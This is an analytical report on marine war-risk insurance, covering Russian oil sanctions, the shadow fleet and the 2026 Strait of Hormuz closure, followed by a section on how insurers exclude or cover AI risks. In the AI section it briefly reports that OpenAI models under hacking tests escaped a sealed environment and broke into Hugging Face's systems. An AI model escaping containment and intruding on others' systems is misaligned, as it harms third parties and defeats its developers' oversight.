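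Clubs do not normally see the price in a sales contract, so they rely on signed statements from their customers, and enforcement depends on those statements being true. *Russian Oil Tracker* (Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main Russian export grade averaged about $57 a barrel in July 2026, well above the EU's cap, but tankers with International Group cover carried 32% of Russia's crude exports and 77% of its oil product exports. Some cargoes may have sold for less than the average, and some of the statements may have been false.

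The clubs' involvement rises and falls with the rules. Tankers with Western owners, flags, operators or insurers carried 27.5% of Russia's crude in October 2025 (S&P Global, 2025, *G7 tankers start to withdraw from Russian crude trades amid tighter sanctions*). Their share fell to 20.3% in March 2026, when rising oil prices left fewer cargoes under the cap (Lin, 2026, *G7 crude tankers withdraw from Russia with Urals rising above price cap*). By May it had risen to 33.2%, which *G7 tankers support high Russian crude exports amid US sanctions exemption* (Lin, 2026) attributes to an American exemption intended to prevent an oil shortage during the war in the Middle East.

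Governments had made a public decision and used insurers to enforce it, as the EU had done with Iran, so none of these changes required an underwriter to think that a Russian cargo had become safer or more dangerous. An insurer that refuses a voyage because it judges the danger too great may accept it for a higher premium or better precautions, and a less cautious rival may take the business. Under sanctions, every insurer in the sanctioning countries has to refuse at once, whatever the premium. The Russian case therefore shares the Iranian one's weakness as evidence of what insurers would do on their own.

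Sanctions also give the target a stronger reason to build substitutes. Russia needed the revenue and had the money for another system, so it could support ships and insurers that might not have been viable as ordinary businesses.

### The fleet outside Western insurance

The ships that provide this alternative make up the "shadow fleet", a term that researchers define in different ways. *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (Hilgenstock, Pavytska and colleagues, 2026) defines a shadow tanker as one with no owner, manager or flag in the G7 countries and their allies, and no International Group cover. By its count, such tankers carried about 0.6 million barrels a day of Russian oil in April 2022. In October 2026 they carried 3.6 million, two-thirds of Russia's seaborne oil exports (KSE Institute, *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker*, 2026). That month 184 of the 285 tankers carrying Russian oil belonged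 to the shadow fleet, and 93% of those 184 were more than 15 years old. Few shadow tankers are likely to have a mortgage from a mainstream bank, so they probably lack the lender that would normally insist on war cover.

Larger totals include tankers that serve Iran and Venezuela or that did not load Russian oil in a given month. *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure* (Polish Institute of International Affairs, 2026) counts over 700 tankers without reliable insurance. *Shadow Tankers Rise* (FleetLeaks, 2026) estimates the worldwide shadow fleet at about 1,000, or 15% to 20% of all tankers.

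Russian insurers provide a growing share of the cover. Hilgenstock and colleagues found Russian insurance on 48 of 176 shadow tankers (27%) in June 2026, and the institute counted 78 of 184 (42%) in October. Russia's state-owned reinsurer backs much of this insurance, so it is partly a state guarantee like Japan's, though far less transparent. The other 106 tankers in October may have been insured by small companies in other countries or not insured at all.

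Certificates seen in the Baltic show a similar shift toward Russian insurers. Estonian officials examined the papers of about 150 tankers in July and August 2024 and found Russian cover on 20% to 25% of them. But they could not require every ship to show its papers, and Insurance Journal's *The Secretive World of Russian Oil Tanker Insurance Revealed* (2024) estimates that they identified insurers for only about 40% of the passing fleet. Owners with something to hide had more reason not to answer. Later, roughly a third of tankers crossing the Baltic presented certificates from Russian or Russian-linked insurers, according to Lloyd's List's *One in three Baltic tanker transits are covered by Russian insurance*, which links the growth partly to approval from India. That approval matters more than Estonia's opinion because a tanker can sail from a Russian Baltic port to India without stopping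 at a European port on the way, and the governments at both ends of the voyage accept its insurer.

Sanctions on the insurers themselves have not reversed the trend. Soglasie, the largest Russian provider in the Baltic, increased its reported coverage there by nearly 40% even after the EU blacklisted it, according to Lloyd's List's *Non-sanctioned Russian insurers increasingly cover Baltic transits*. Balance's business, which was not under sanctions, grew even faster.

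The quality of this cover is hard to judge until someone makes a claim. The trade publication Reinsurance News writes that Russian insurers have supplied liability cover "or at least the documentation". Some of the documentation is false. Insurance Journal's *Sanctioned Russian Oil Ships Using Fake Insurance, Ukraine Says* (2026) reports that Ukraine's foreign intelligence service found that the tanker Paz, which is under American, British and EU sanctions, carried a certificate from a German company, Seaguard P&I, that did not exist. The company's supposed address was a block of flats. Ukraine is a party to the war, but its claim that no such company exists in Germany is easy to check.

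A large spill in 2026 tested the system. The Caroline Bezengi, a 25-year-old tanker, left the Russian port of Novorossiysk in May with about 800,000 barrels of crude for India. An explosion flooded its engine room off Yemen on 8 June, the crew abandoned it three days later, and it ran onto rocks off Oman on 30 June, according to FleetLeaks' *Shadow Fleet's Dark Legacy* (2026). Oil reached the mainland, and estimates of the clean-up cost ranged from $200 million to $500 million. By early September, the registered owner had dissolved, the flag state had suspended its registry for fraud, and no insurer had come forward, FleetLeaks reported. Greenpeace and some security sources suspected a limpet mine. If they are right, even a reputable P&I club might have disputed the claim as a war loss, so Oman would have needed the owner to hold war liability cover as well. But a reputable club would at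 least have given Oman a solvent company to sue.

European governments have responded by pressing the parties that accept such ships. Several now check insurance in the Baltic and North Seas, and they detained more than a dozen tankers in EU waters between 2025 and 2026, PISM found. Brookings' *Stiffening European sanctions against the Russian oil trade* argues that encouraging flag states to demand adequate insurance would be the most efficient approach. Some registries turned tankers away, and detentions made false flags riskier, but Russia could use its own flag instead, as *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* from the British defence institute RUSI explains. The Russian registry gained 107 vessels between January 2025 and June 2026, according to *Russian flag refuge* (2026) from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA). By October, ships under the Russian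 flag carried 44% of the shadow fleet's oil, KSE Institute found.

On 23 November 2026 the European Commission proposed banning all tankers insured in Russia, according to Xinhua's *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia* (2026). All 27 member states must approve the proposal, and the Commission has not defined "insured in Russia". FleetLeaks' *EU Proposes Ban on Russia-Insured Oil Tankers* (2026) reports that an analyst at S&P Global expected little immediate effect. The company had found that none of the oil and chemical tankers that unloaded in the Netherlands that month had a Russian insurer.

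## Whether insurers or danger stopped traffic through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

In 2012, governments ordered insurers to stop covering Iranian oil. In the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, insurers changed their terms on their own judgment, which makes it a better test of whether insurers can close a route. But the effect of insurance is harder to isolate in this case, because the attacks that alarmed insurers also gave shipowners and crews reason to stay away.

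### The first week of the war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February. At 14:00 UTC that day, a bulk carrier in the strait received a radio message from the navy of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps banning all ships from passing. The carrier turned back, according to the maritime security company Ambrey (2026). That evening, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which sends security advisories to merchant ships, noted in *Strait of Hormuz (SoH) Transit status* (2026) that a radio message could not legally close the strait and that ships were still passing, though in smaller numbers.

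Projectiles hit four tankers in the region the next day. By then at least 150 ships had anchored in and around the strait, according to *Marine Insurers Cancel War Risk Cover as Iran Conflict Escalates* (Chow, 2026). The traffic figures below come from a later advisory (JMIC, 2026), which counted cargo ships of at least 1,000 gross tons that were broadcasting their positions, so they exclude ships that had switched off their trackers.

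| Date | Cargo ships | Tankers | Threats and attacks | Insurers |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| 28 February | 98 | 50 | Radio ban on all ships | First P&I club gives notice |
| 1 March | 18 | 3 | Four tankers hit in the region | Most other clubs give notice |
| 2 March | 7 | 3 | Guard Corps adviser threatens to burn ships | Most underwriters offer no cover for the strait |
| 3 March | 1 | 0 | Two anchored ships hit in the Gulf of Oman | Joint War Committee widens its list |
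| 4 March | 2 | 0 | Container ship hit in the strait | |
| 5 March | 4 | 2 | | Most clubs' notices take effect |
| 6 March | 4 | 2 | Tug hit while helping the container ship | |

The Joint War Committee added Bahrain, Djibouti, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar to its list on 3 March and enlarged the listed waters around them. The change was due to take effect after 72 hours, according to the Hong Kong shipowners' association, HKSOA (2026). But the committee had already listed the Gulf, Iran and the Omani peninsula that forms the southern side of the strait. Underwriters could therefore raise the price of a transit on 28 February without waiting for a new list, and the new list came too late to have caused the fall in traffic.

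### The club cover that ended

All twelve clubs in the International Group gave notice on part of their war cover, according to Dyson (2026). Most did so on 1 March, with effect from 5 March. The UK P&I Club gave notice on 28 February, with effect from midnight on 3 March, its chief underwriting officer announced (Beveridge, 2026).

The other notices, like West P&I's, ended war cover for customers on fixed premiums but did not change owners' mutual P&I cover. Skuld's *General notice of cancellation in respect of certain war risks* (2026) applied to charterers, yachts, offshore vessels and those shipowners who had bought fixed-premium cover. West's notice also ended some optional war cover that mutual members had bought on top of their ordinary entry, as Mertens set out. London P&I Club's *Notice of Cancellation of Cover in respect of certain War Risks* (2026) confirmed that the extra war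 liability cover that comes with a mutual entry also continued.

A tanker owner with an ordinary club entry kept its P&I cover after 5 March, along with the certificates that ports require. CSIS's statement that "P&I war-risk cover was removed for the strait on March 5" is therefore too broad. The Lloyd's Market Association describes the cancellations as a small number of fixed-premium policies for charterers, but Skuld's notice also covered some owners.

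The cancelled cover was soon available again. The UK Club was offering to restore it, with restrictions, by 2 March. Skuld's customers had to wait until 9 March, four days after their cover ended.

The clubs' notices could still have kept some ships out of the strait. A charterer without war liability cover has a reason not to hire a ship for the Gulf. Because the clubs' continuing war cover only tops up the hull insurer's, an owner who could not get a hull quotation might also have had a gap in liability cover. For most owners, though, the hull underwriters' decisions mattered more than these notices.

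### How much traffic was normal

Published accounts of the collapse use very different baselines for normal traffic. JMIC's historical average is about 138 ships a day, and S&P Global's average for February was 135. *Strait of Hormuz Disruptions* (2026), from the United Nations trade agency UNCTAD, gives 129 for 1 to 27 February. Kyiv Post's *Facts About Strait of Hormuz Shipping Blockade* (2026) quotes about 120 from Lloyd's List. But Windward reports a seven-day average of about 77, and the logistics news site trans.info gives the same figure as the daily average for January.

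The lower figure probably leaves out smaller ships. JMIC's daily table covers ships of 1,000 gross tons and up, while the Lloyd's List Intelligence data that the Lloyd's Market Association used in March start at 10,000 deadweight tons. A threshold that high could plausibly explain the gap, but neither Windward nor trans.info says which ships it counted.

The collapse is about the same size with either baseline. Traffic fell 95% from 77 ships to the four that Windward counted on 3 March, or 99% from 138 to the single ship that JMIC counted that day. But mixing the two series can mislead. JMIC's 18 ships on 1 March were 87% below its own average of 138, but someone who compared them with the baseline of 77 would get a fall of 77% and might conclude that much of the traffic had lasted until the clubs acted.

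### The case that insurers closed the strait

CSIS calls the closure a straightforward case of military force, but adds that the withdrawal of insurance was "a major factor" because it made the economic risk too high for shipowners. In a report described in trans.info's *The insurance market can now shut a trade lane faster than warships*, the research firm Ti Insight goes further and argues that insurance became one of the mechanisms that shut the strait. It notes that premiums reached 1% of a ship's value within 48 hours, and that underwriters quoted 5% to 7.5% for some ships with American, British or Israeli links, or refused to cover them.

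The reports of refusals are more persuasive than CSIS's date of 5 March. On 2 March Saul and Jones (2026) reported for Reuters that most underwriters were not offering cover for the strait, and that the 1% rate applied only to other Gulf waters. A day later Dyson described hull war cover for a transit as "almost impossible" to buy. The Japanese insurer MS&AD told Reuters it had suspended several kinds of war insurance around Iran. Those refusals could have kept ships out of the strait days before any club's cover ended.

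Windward's analyst Michelle Wiese Bockmann told Global Reinsurance that the cause of the collapse in traffic "wasn't just physical strikes, but the withdrawal of reinsurance". In its own article, however, Windward attributes the first collapse to attacks and military threats, and expects insurers to influence mainly how quickly traffic resumes.

For most tankers, prices at the time do not support the claim in The National's opinion article *How insurance could become a vital line of defence for Gulf shipping* (2026) that insurers raised premiums until the voyage became unprofitable. Chow put the cost of hiring a very large tanker from the Gulf to China at $12 million or more on 2 March, so a 1% premium on a $100 million ship would have taken little of it. By 16 March, cover for the strait itself cost around 5% of a ship's value, according to Bloomberg's *Shipping Insurance Costs to Cross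 Hormuz Soar After Ship Attacks* (2026). At the end of the month, the freight rate given in Lin's *Human life concerns prevent Hormuz transits, says Columbia CEO* (2026) came to about $17 million for a typical cargo of 270,000 tonnes. A 5% premium on the same $100 million ship would have taken 29% of that, or about $2.50 a barrel, when the benchmark price of Dubai crude had risen by more than $50 a barrel since the war began.

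Ships with American links faced much higher prices. Green, in *The insurance industry's biggest problem in the Gulf is a misconception*, cites quotes of $10 million to $14 million for a very large tanker with such links. That would have taken well over half of the same freight, so price alone might have stopped some of these voyages.

Tizes argues in *The Insurance Chokepoint* that danger and insurance compound each other rather than being competing explanations. Captains judge a passage too dangerous, underwriters raise prices or add exclusions, and charterers and banks then become harder to satisfy. He regards this as a deliberate Iranian strategy, and cites a ship that Iranian sea drones disabled but did not sink on 11 March. His description of how the pressures build up is believable, but it leaves open whether ships would have returned if insurers had offered cheap cover while the attacks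 continued.

### The evidence that danger was enough

Loss of club cover cannot explain the initial fall in traffic, because no club's notice had taken effect by 2 March, when only seven cargo ships passed, 95% below JMIC's average. Owners could have been acting in anticipation, since a ship that entered the Gulf that day might still have been there when its cover ended. But ships already inside had the same reason to leave before their cover ended, and the number leaving fell from 55 on 28 February to 12 on 1 March and five on 2 March. Many of those ships had probably bought a week's hull cover on their way in, which would still have been in force.

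Attacks were frequent relative to traffic. JMIC counted 36 transits from 1 to 6 March. Its advisory of 21 March, JMIC (2026), lists four vessels hit in the strait over those six days, including a tanker at anchor and the tug. JMIC found no consistent pattern of Western ownership among the vessels attacked, so an owner could not rely on a neutral flag for safety.

The list of 3 March also covered the Bab al-Mandab, the strait between Yemen and Djibouti at the other end of the listed area. Nobody attacked ships there in the following weeks, and cargo ship transits rose from 16 on 28 February to 42 on 6 March. The listing alone evidently did not keep ships away, although conditions differed from those in Hormuz because the clubs' notices did not extend to the Bab al-Mandab and rates there were probably lower.

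Insurers deny that they stopped the traffic. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed the main war underwriters at Lloyd's in the first week after the strikes and found that 88% of those who replied still had an appetite for hull war risks, including ships with American or British links. More than 90% would still cover cargo. The association did not publish the number of replies, and it represents these underwriters, who have an interest in not being blamed. Having an "appetite" for a risk is also weaker than offering to cover it. An underwriter who would insure a ship at anchor off Dubai but not in the strait could truthfully have said yes, so the survey and the reports of refusals may both be accurate.

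Cover for transits seems to have become easier to find within days. *Insurers Say War Cover Still Available for Gulf Voyages* (Schuler, 2026) reports that by 5 March the association's chief executive, Sheila Cameron, understood that underwriters were making offers to ships that wanted to pass through the strait. Few owners seem to have been looking for cover. On 19 March, Patrick Tiernan, the chief executive of Lloyd's, called such requests "pretty rare" (Claims Journal, *Lloyd’s CEO Says It’s Critical Mideast War Cover Stays Available*, 2026).

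Some tanker owners bought insurance but still avoided the strait. S&P Global's *Tankers take insurance at record premiums; yet stay away from Hormuz* (2026) reported that at least four tanker companies, mostly Greek, had paid the new rates by 9 March, but that most were avoiding the strait out of concern for their crews. At the end of March, chartering staff at two tanker owners told S&P Global that their companies had war insurance but management would not allow calls at Gulf ports.

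This would be the best evidence against the insurance explanation if the policies clearly covered a transit, but the rates S&P Global reported on 9 March were mostly between 0.75% and 1%, about what brokers had quoted for Gulf waters outside the strait. Some of the owners may therefore have insured ships that were waiting in the Gulf, and might have had to pay more to leave it. The owners nevertheless gave safety as their reason, as did people outside the insurance industry. Mark O'Neil, whose company Columbia manages 585 ships, told Lin that owners and cargo interests put human life ahead of commercial considerations.

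Iran also decided who could pass. The Lloyd's Market Association reported 111 transits by larger ships for most of March, over 60% of them by ships that had links to Iran or had negotiated its consent. Tizes infers from this that Western shipping had excluded itself under commercial pressure. But shadow-fleet tankers' share of the traffic would have risen under either explanation, because they had less to fear from Iran and also depended less on London's insurers. Mainstream ships with Iranian consent are better evidence because they still needed insurance. If many of them sailed, they must have been able to get cover once the threat of attack had gone, but the published figures do not count them separately.

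### The American reinsurance scheme

President Trump treated insurance as part of the problem from the start. On 3 March he told the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a government lender and insurer, to support shipping in the Gulf. Three days later the DFC announced a $20 billion reinsurance facility for ships and cargo. According to Tizes, it doubled the facility to $40 billion in April and added liability cover, with the government providing half the money and a group of American insurers led by Chubb providing the rest. The World Economic Forum's *How war in the Middle East is turning governments into insurers* (2026) explained that the facility was revolving, so capacity became available again as each voyage ended.

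The scheme's size was hardly the obstacle. Cameron estimated in early March that the roughly 1,000 ships in and around the Gulf had a combined hull value of just over $25 billion. The scheme would also have had to cover cargo and liabilities, but the ships would not all have sailed at once.

The obstacle was that the government would offer the cover only when the navy could escort ships through the strait. Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, told investors this on 22 April, adding that a ship had to buy the cover to join a convoy. The navy began guiding ships along the Omani coast on 4 May. Trump paused the operation two days later, after two confirmed transits. Tizes found that by mid-June the facility had still not provided cover on any meaningful scale.

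Steve Ogullukian, an underwriting director at the American Club, told Green that nobody seemed to have taken the cover, and that this supported his view that fear was keeping ships away. His club sells marine insurance. His conclusion also goes further than the evidence, because the scheme offered cover only to escorted ships, so nobody learned whether cheap public insurance would have persuaded an owner to sail without an escort. Japan's 2012 guarantee had worked because its tankers lacked only insurance, whereas ships in the Gulf in 2026 also lacked protection.

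### Rates and traffic after the June truce

Iran and the United States signed a preliminary peace agreement on 18 June that allowed 30 days for clearing mines. The next day Chubb and several Lloyd's syndicates launched a separate consortium (Insurance Journal, *Chubb Leads New Lloyd’s War Risk Consortium for Hormuz Shipping*, 2026). Unlike the DFC's facility, it sells policies directly to shipowners and cargo owners, with up to $200 million each for hull, liability and cargo. Rates fell from 4.5–6% of a ship's value to 3–4%, according to Lin's *War cover available for Hormuz trades but transit challenges remain* (2026), and traffic recovered to 35 ships on 22 June.

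The recovery soon faltered. Skuld's *Maritime security update* (2026) reported that by 29 June the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, had paused its plan to evacuate waiting ships after an attack in the Gulf of Oman. In July Iran stepped up attacks on ships using the Omani side of the strait. The IMO recorded eight hits between 13 and 20 July. S&P Global's *Middle East shipping insurance costs rise on Hormuz risks* (2026) reported that insurance rates had risen within weeks from 1–3% to 7.5–10%.

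S&P Global's ship-tracking data allow a rough comparison of price and traffic on one consistent count:

| Period | Quoted additional premium | Transits a day |
|---|---:|---:|
| February | 0.1% to 0.25% | 135 |
| Mid-March | About 5% | 1 to 4 |
| 22 June | 3% to 4% | 35 |
| 21 July | 7.5% to 10% | 10 |

Traffic was several times higher in July than in mid-March, even though the premium had roughly doubled, so the premium was probably not the main limit on traffic. Freight rates were also higher. On 22 July the rate for a Gulf cargo to China was about $21 million, and the premium on a $100 million tanker would have taken 36% to 48% of that. Some of the ships counted had links to Iran and may have paid no London premium. Even so, the figures suggest that owners willing to accept the danger could often afford the insurance.

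Underwriters' prices also seem to have followed the danger fairly closely. Sixteen ships passed on 20 July. At that rate, 128 ships would have passed during the eight days in which eight were hit, giving each about a 6% chance of being hit. The actual chance was probably lower, because traffic was probably heavier earlier in the week, and most hits do not destroy a ship. An underwriter charging 7.5% was therefore allowing a wide margin, but the price was of the same order as the risk.

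Insurers' refusal to quote may have mattered more in July than the prices they charged. Marcus Baker of the broker Marsh estimated that the world's insurers could commit $2.5 billion to $3 billion to a single hull risk, at least 25 times the value of most ships using the strait. Yet he found underwriters increasingly reluctant to quote and saw a risk that they would pull back further. Later in the summer, Lloyd's List reported rates above 10% for some owners and suggested that insurers' willingness to take the risk might be turning into the main constraint on Gulf shipping. The underwriters' choice in July not to use capital they had is closer to gating than anything the clubs did in March.

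### The Red Sea in August

The Houthis declared their embargo on Saudi shipping on 20 July. The next day 29 ships passed through the Bab al-Mandab, down from 41, and the number of tankers fell from 16 to seven. The premium had risen only from about 0.3% of a ship's value to 0.5%, or an extra $200,000 for a $100 million ship. Daily counts vary, but the higher premium is unlikely to have turned back half the tankers, and the threat itself is a more likely cause.

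The insurers acted three weeks later. On 11 August a projectile hit the cargo ship Tihamah off Yemen and killed four sailors. The next day five clubs gave notice that they were cancelling their fixed-premium war cover for the area (Lin, 2026, *War risk insurers withdraw cover for Red Sea insurance following deadly incident*). As in March, the clubs' reinsurers had cancelled first. London P&I Club again left mutual cover in place and promised terms on which customers could buy back the cancelled cover (*Notice of Cancellation of Cover in respect of certain War Risks*, 2026).

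Mertens (2026), in *Notice of Cancellation and Reinstatement in respect of non-mutual War Risk Business*, reported that West P&I's reinsurers sent "cancellation and immediate reinstatement" in a single notice. They evidently meant to change the terms and continue the cover. West's customers still had to wait for the club to arrange its own buy-back, so a reinsurer's change of terms could briefly leave a charterer without cover.

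Tizes draws on an earlier Red Sea crisis to argue that insurance can keep ships away after the fighting stops. The Joint War Committee extended its Red Sea listing in December 2023, during the Houthis' first campaign against shipping, and container traffic through the Suez Canal fell by about two-thirds within weeks. The big container lines were still sailing around Africa at the end of 2025, although the Houthis had announced a ceasefire that November. Premiums had not returned to normal and the area was still on the list. But the lines had a safe alternative route and may just have been waiting to see whether the ceasefire, then only weeks old, would hold.

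### The Tanker War of the 1980s

Iran and Iraq attacked hundreds of merchant ships in the Tanker War, part of their war in the 1980s. JMIC noted in its advisory of 28 February that the strait had stayed open under naval escort despite missiles and mines. Ti Insight and The National treat this as evidence that insurance explains why traffic stopped in 2026. Ti Insight argues that insurers in the 1980s raised their prices but kept offering cover, and The National points out that the violence was much greater then.

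Premiums during the Tanker War weaken this argument. Daniel Tadros of the American Club told Lin that war premiums then reached 5% to 7.5%, at least as high as the rates for most of the spring of 2026. Ships kept sailing at that price, so high premiums alone do not close the strait. If insurers stopped traffic in 2026, they must have done so by refusing cover. Tizes suggests they might be quicker to refuse now because the clubs' reinsurance is concentrated in one programme that renews each February, and because syndicates tend to decline risks they cannot estimate.

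The danger had also changed. Naval escorts in the 1980s mostly faced ships and small boats, whereas the threat in 2026 included drones and missiles, which The National considers much harder to stop. Reuters reported on 10 March 2026 that Iran had laid about a dozen mines, though as of 21 March JMIC had not confirmed any in the strait. Iran had also announced a ban on all ships, and no navy escorted merchant ships through the strait for the first two months. Given these differences, comparing the two periods cannot isolate the insurers' effect on traffic.

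### What records of quotations would show

The clubs' cover ended after traffic had collapsed, so its loss cannot have caused the collapse, though it may have delayed the return of some chartered ships. Hull underwriters stopped quoting within the same 48 hours as the first attacks, so daily traffic counts cannot separate the effects of the two. The behaviour of insured owners, the traffic at the Bab al-Mandab and the higher traffic at July's prices all suggest that most mainstream ships would have stayed away in March even with cheap cover. They do not show that every ship would have, and the insurance market could have been a separate obstacle for an owner with American links and a willing crew.

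Brokers hold records that could narrow the dispute. The relevant ones would cover every request for insurance from 28 February onwards, including the hour, the ship's ownership and flag, whether the route included the strait, each underwriter's answer, the price and conditions, and whether the owner bought the policy and sailed. If underwriters refused many requests, that would support the claim that insurers stopped the traffic, whereas the insurers' reply that danger stopped it would gain support if many owners turned down offers at 1%, or bought cover but did not sail.

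Counting only insurers' refusals would understate how many voyages a lack of insurance stopped. If a broker told an owner on 1 March that nobody was quoting for the strait, the owner may never have formally requested cover. Requests could then have been rare, as Tiernan observed, even if insurers had stopped the traffic. The record would also have to include owners' internal decisions, captains' refusals to sail, and any voyages that banks or charterers blocked for lack of cover.

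The best evidence would come from ships that faced only the danger or only the lack of insurance. If ships with valid cover for the strait but no Iranian consent stayed at anchor, danger was enough to stop them. If ships with Iranian consent waited because no underwriter would offer them cover, insurance was stopping voyages that could otherwise have gone ahead.

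## What insurers exclude and what they sell for AI

War underwriters could refuse a voyage through the Strait of Hormuz within hours because they negotiated each voyage separately. Most insurance that applies to AI in the United States is annual business cover written for other risks, and insurers change it much more slowly. During 2026, many insurers got permission to exclude AI from that cover, while a few specialist firms sold policies written for AI.

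### Ordinary policies that may pay for AI harm

Four common policies matter most for AI. Commercial general liability insurance pays when a company's operations or products injure someone or damage physical property. It also covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. Technology errors and omissions insurance covers a customer's financial loss when the policyholder's technology product or service fails. Cyber insurance covers losses from data breaches and attacks on computer systems, including the policyholder's own costs. Directors' and officers' insurance pays when, for example, shareholders sue a company's leaders for misleading them about its AI.

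Some AI losses fall outside all four. Criminals used AI-generated imitations of executives to take $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. To be covered for that kind of loss, a business normally needs a separate crime policy, which, CSIS notes, most businesses do not have. Other losses are too small to matter to an insurer. Air Canada's liability for false information from its chatbot came to 812 Canadian dollars, probably less than the deductible on any large company's policy.

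Where a policy does fit, insurers have mostly paid for AI losses because nothing in the wording excluded them (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). This is the silent cover that Trout described. According to CSIS, a July 2026 report from Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the report, but AIUC gains if companies worry about silent cover, because it sells the alternative.

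Silent cover leaves insurers and policyholders unsure what a policy covers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when the models escaped a sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face would normally claim its response costs under its own cyber policy. It is less clear which type of policy would cover a claim against OpenAI. General liability policies often exclude losses of electronic data, and errors and omissions cover is designed mainly for claims by customers, whereas Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. A post-mortem of the incident, with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, advised companies to check how their cyber and technology policies define "user". If a user has to be an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does.

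CSIS illustrates the gaps with a chart from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, which sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight types of corporate policy. Of its 112 cells, 90 (80%) are marked "Excluded", 13 "Available" and nine "Limited". Most of those exclusions would appear in any year, although CSIS presents the chart as showing insurers' retreat. An employment policy, for instance, has never paid for a data breach. If each of the 14 risks had full cover under exactly one type of policy, 98 cells (88%) would still be marked "Excluded". The chart does show real gaps, because some of the risks have no cover under any of the eight types of policy.

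### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms on which most American general liability insurers base their policies. In January 2026 it introduced three optional endorsements on generative AI. Verisk summarised them for Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*:

| Form | Harm excluded | Part of the policy affected |
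|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | General liability |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | General liability |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage | Products and completed work |

Suppose a manufacturer uses a chatbot to write an advertisement that defames a competitor. An insurer that had attached either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 to the policy could refuse the claim. If the manufacturer instead used the chatbot to write control software for a machine that later crushed someone's hand, CG 40 47 might exclude the claim, but CG 40 48 would not.

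The forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI. American courts usually read that phrase broadly, requiring only a fairly loose causal link, but they also tend to read exclusions narrowly when the wording is unclear. Lyons expects disputes over how far the new forms reach. CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video and code. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes thousands of defective products on a production line. This kind of loss makes insurers nervous, but it is unclear whether the form would exclude it, because the system only accepts or rejects parts and a court would have to decide whether that counts as creating a "response".

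The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, had proposed a much wider exclusion. It would remove cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products and services that incorporate the technology. CSIS objects that a company could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI was involved. That could happen, and the company might lose the insurer's help with its legal defence as well as any payout. But plaintiffs usually want the defendant to be insured, so a careful lawyer would avoid mentioning AI if the case could succeed without it. The exclusion would do the most damage in cases where the plaintiff has to mention AI, such as a discrimination claim over an AI hiring tool.

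On 10 July 2026 Verisk confirmed that ISO was also drafting exclusions for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Most current agents run on generative models, so CG 40 47 probably already applies to many of them. A separate form could still help an insurer willing to cover a company's chatbot but not an agent that can move the company's money.

Some insurers use sub-limits instead of exclusions. A $10 million cyber policy might pay no more than $500,000 for losses involving AI. The policy still nominally covers AI, and the company that bought it may not notice the lower limit until it makes a claim.

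### Permission to exclude and actual exclusion

An ISO form has no effect on a policyholder until an insurer adopts it. The insurer usually files the form with each state where it wants to use it, and the state's insurance commissioner approves or rejects it. The insurer can then attach an approved form to policies, normally at renewal.

The Information reported on 23 April 2026 that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests by subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI-related damages. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and Tokio Marine are among the insurers that have sought them.

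Neither figure measures how many businesses have lost cover. One insurance group can file through several subsidiaries in many states, so the number of requests is a poor guide to the number of policies. A count of requests may also treat a narrow form like CG 40 48 the same as a nearly total exclusion. But it can understate the use of exclusions because it omits surplus lines insurers, which specialise in unusual risks and generally do not need a state's approval for their wording. A company with an unusual AI business may well buy its cover from them.

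AIG sought approval for an exclusion, warning that claims from generative AI would "likely increase over time", but said it had no current plans to use the exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler in July that the filings would probably lead to adoption. She said insurers were still deciding what to do, and nobody would know how widely they were using the forms until renewals came in. CSIS also expects exclusions to become normal at the next round of renewals, but says there is general agreement that today's ordinary policies cover AI.

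### Policies written for AI

The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold a product called aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target, such as an accuracy or error rate, for one use of AI, and the policy pays if the model falls short. For example, if a lender buys a tool that is supposed to misread no more than 2% of mortgage documents and it misreads 5%, the policy pays even if nobody has sued. Munich Re can test the tool before setting a price, and it has insured a mortgage-screening system it evaluated itself.

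This design suits a tool with a narrow job, but it would not cover some of the most serious risks of a frontier model. If a model gave an attacker accurate instructions for breaking into a hospital's computers, it would not have missed an accuracy target, so the policy would not pay. The people harmed would also not be the policyholders.

Armilla AI sells cover for underperformance, false or inaccurate output and breaches of regulation, with limits up to $25 million per customer. As a managing general agent, it designs and sells policies while other insurers, the Lloyd's syndicates Chaucer and Axis, bear the losses. Testudo Global launched its policy in January 2026 for medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI. Litigation triggers the cover, which is "claims-made", meaning that the policy in force when someone makes the claim pays. An insurer can therefore leave the market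 faster than with an older kind of policy, under which it can owe money years later for harm that occurred while the policy was in force.

AIUC offers up to $50 million in coverage per customer and insures the voice-generation company ElevenLabs. It links its insurance to AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents, which combines an audit of the company's controls with technical tests. A customer can therefore improve its standing with the insurer by changing its product, as a homeowner can by fitting a stronger roof. It will take years of claims to establish whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

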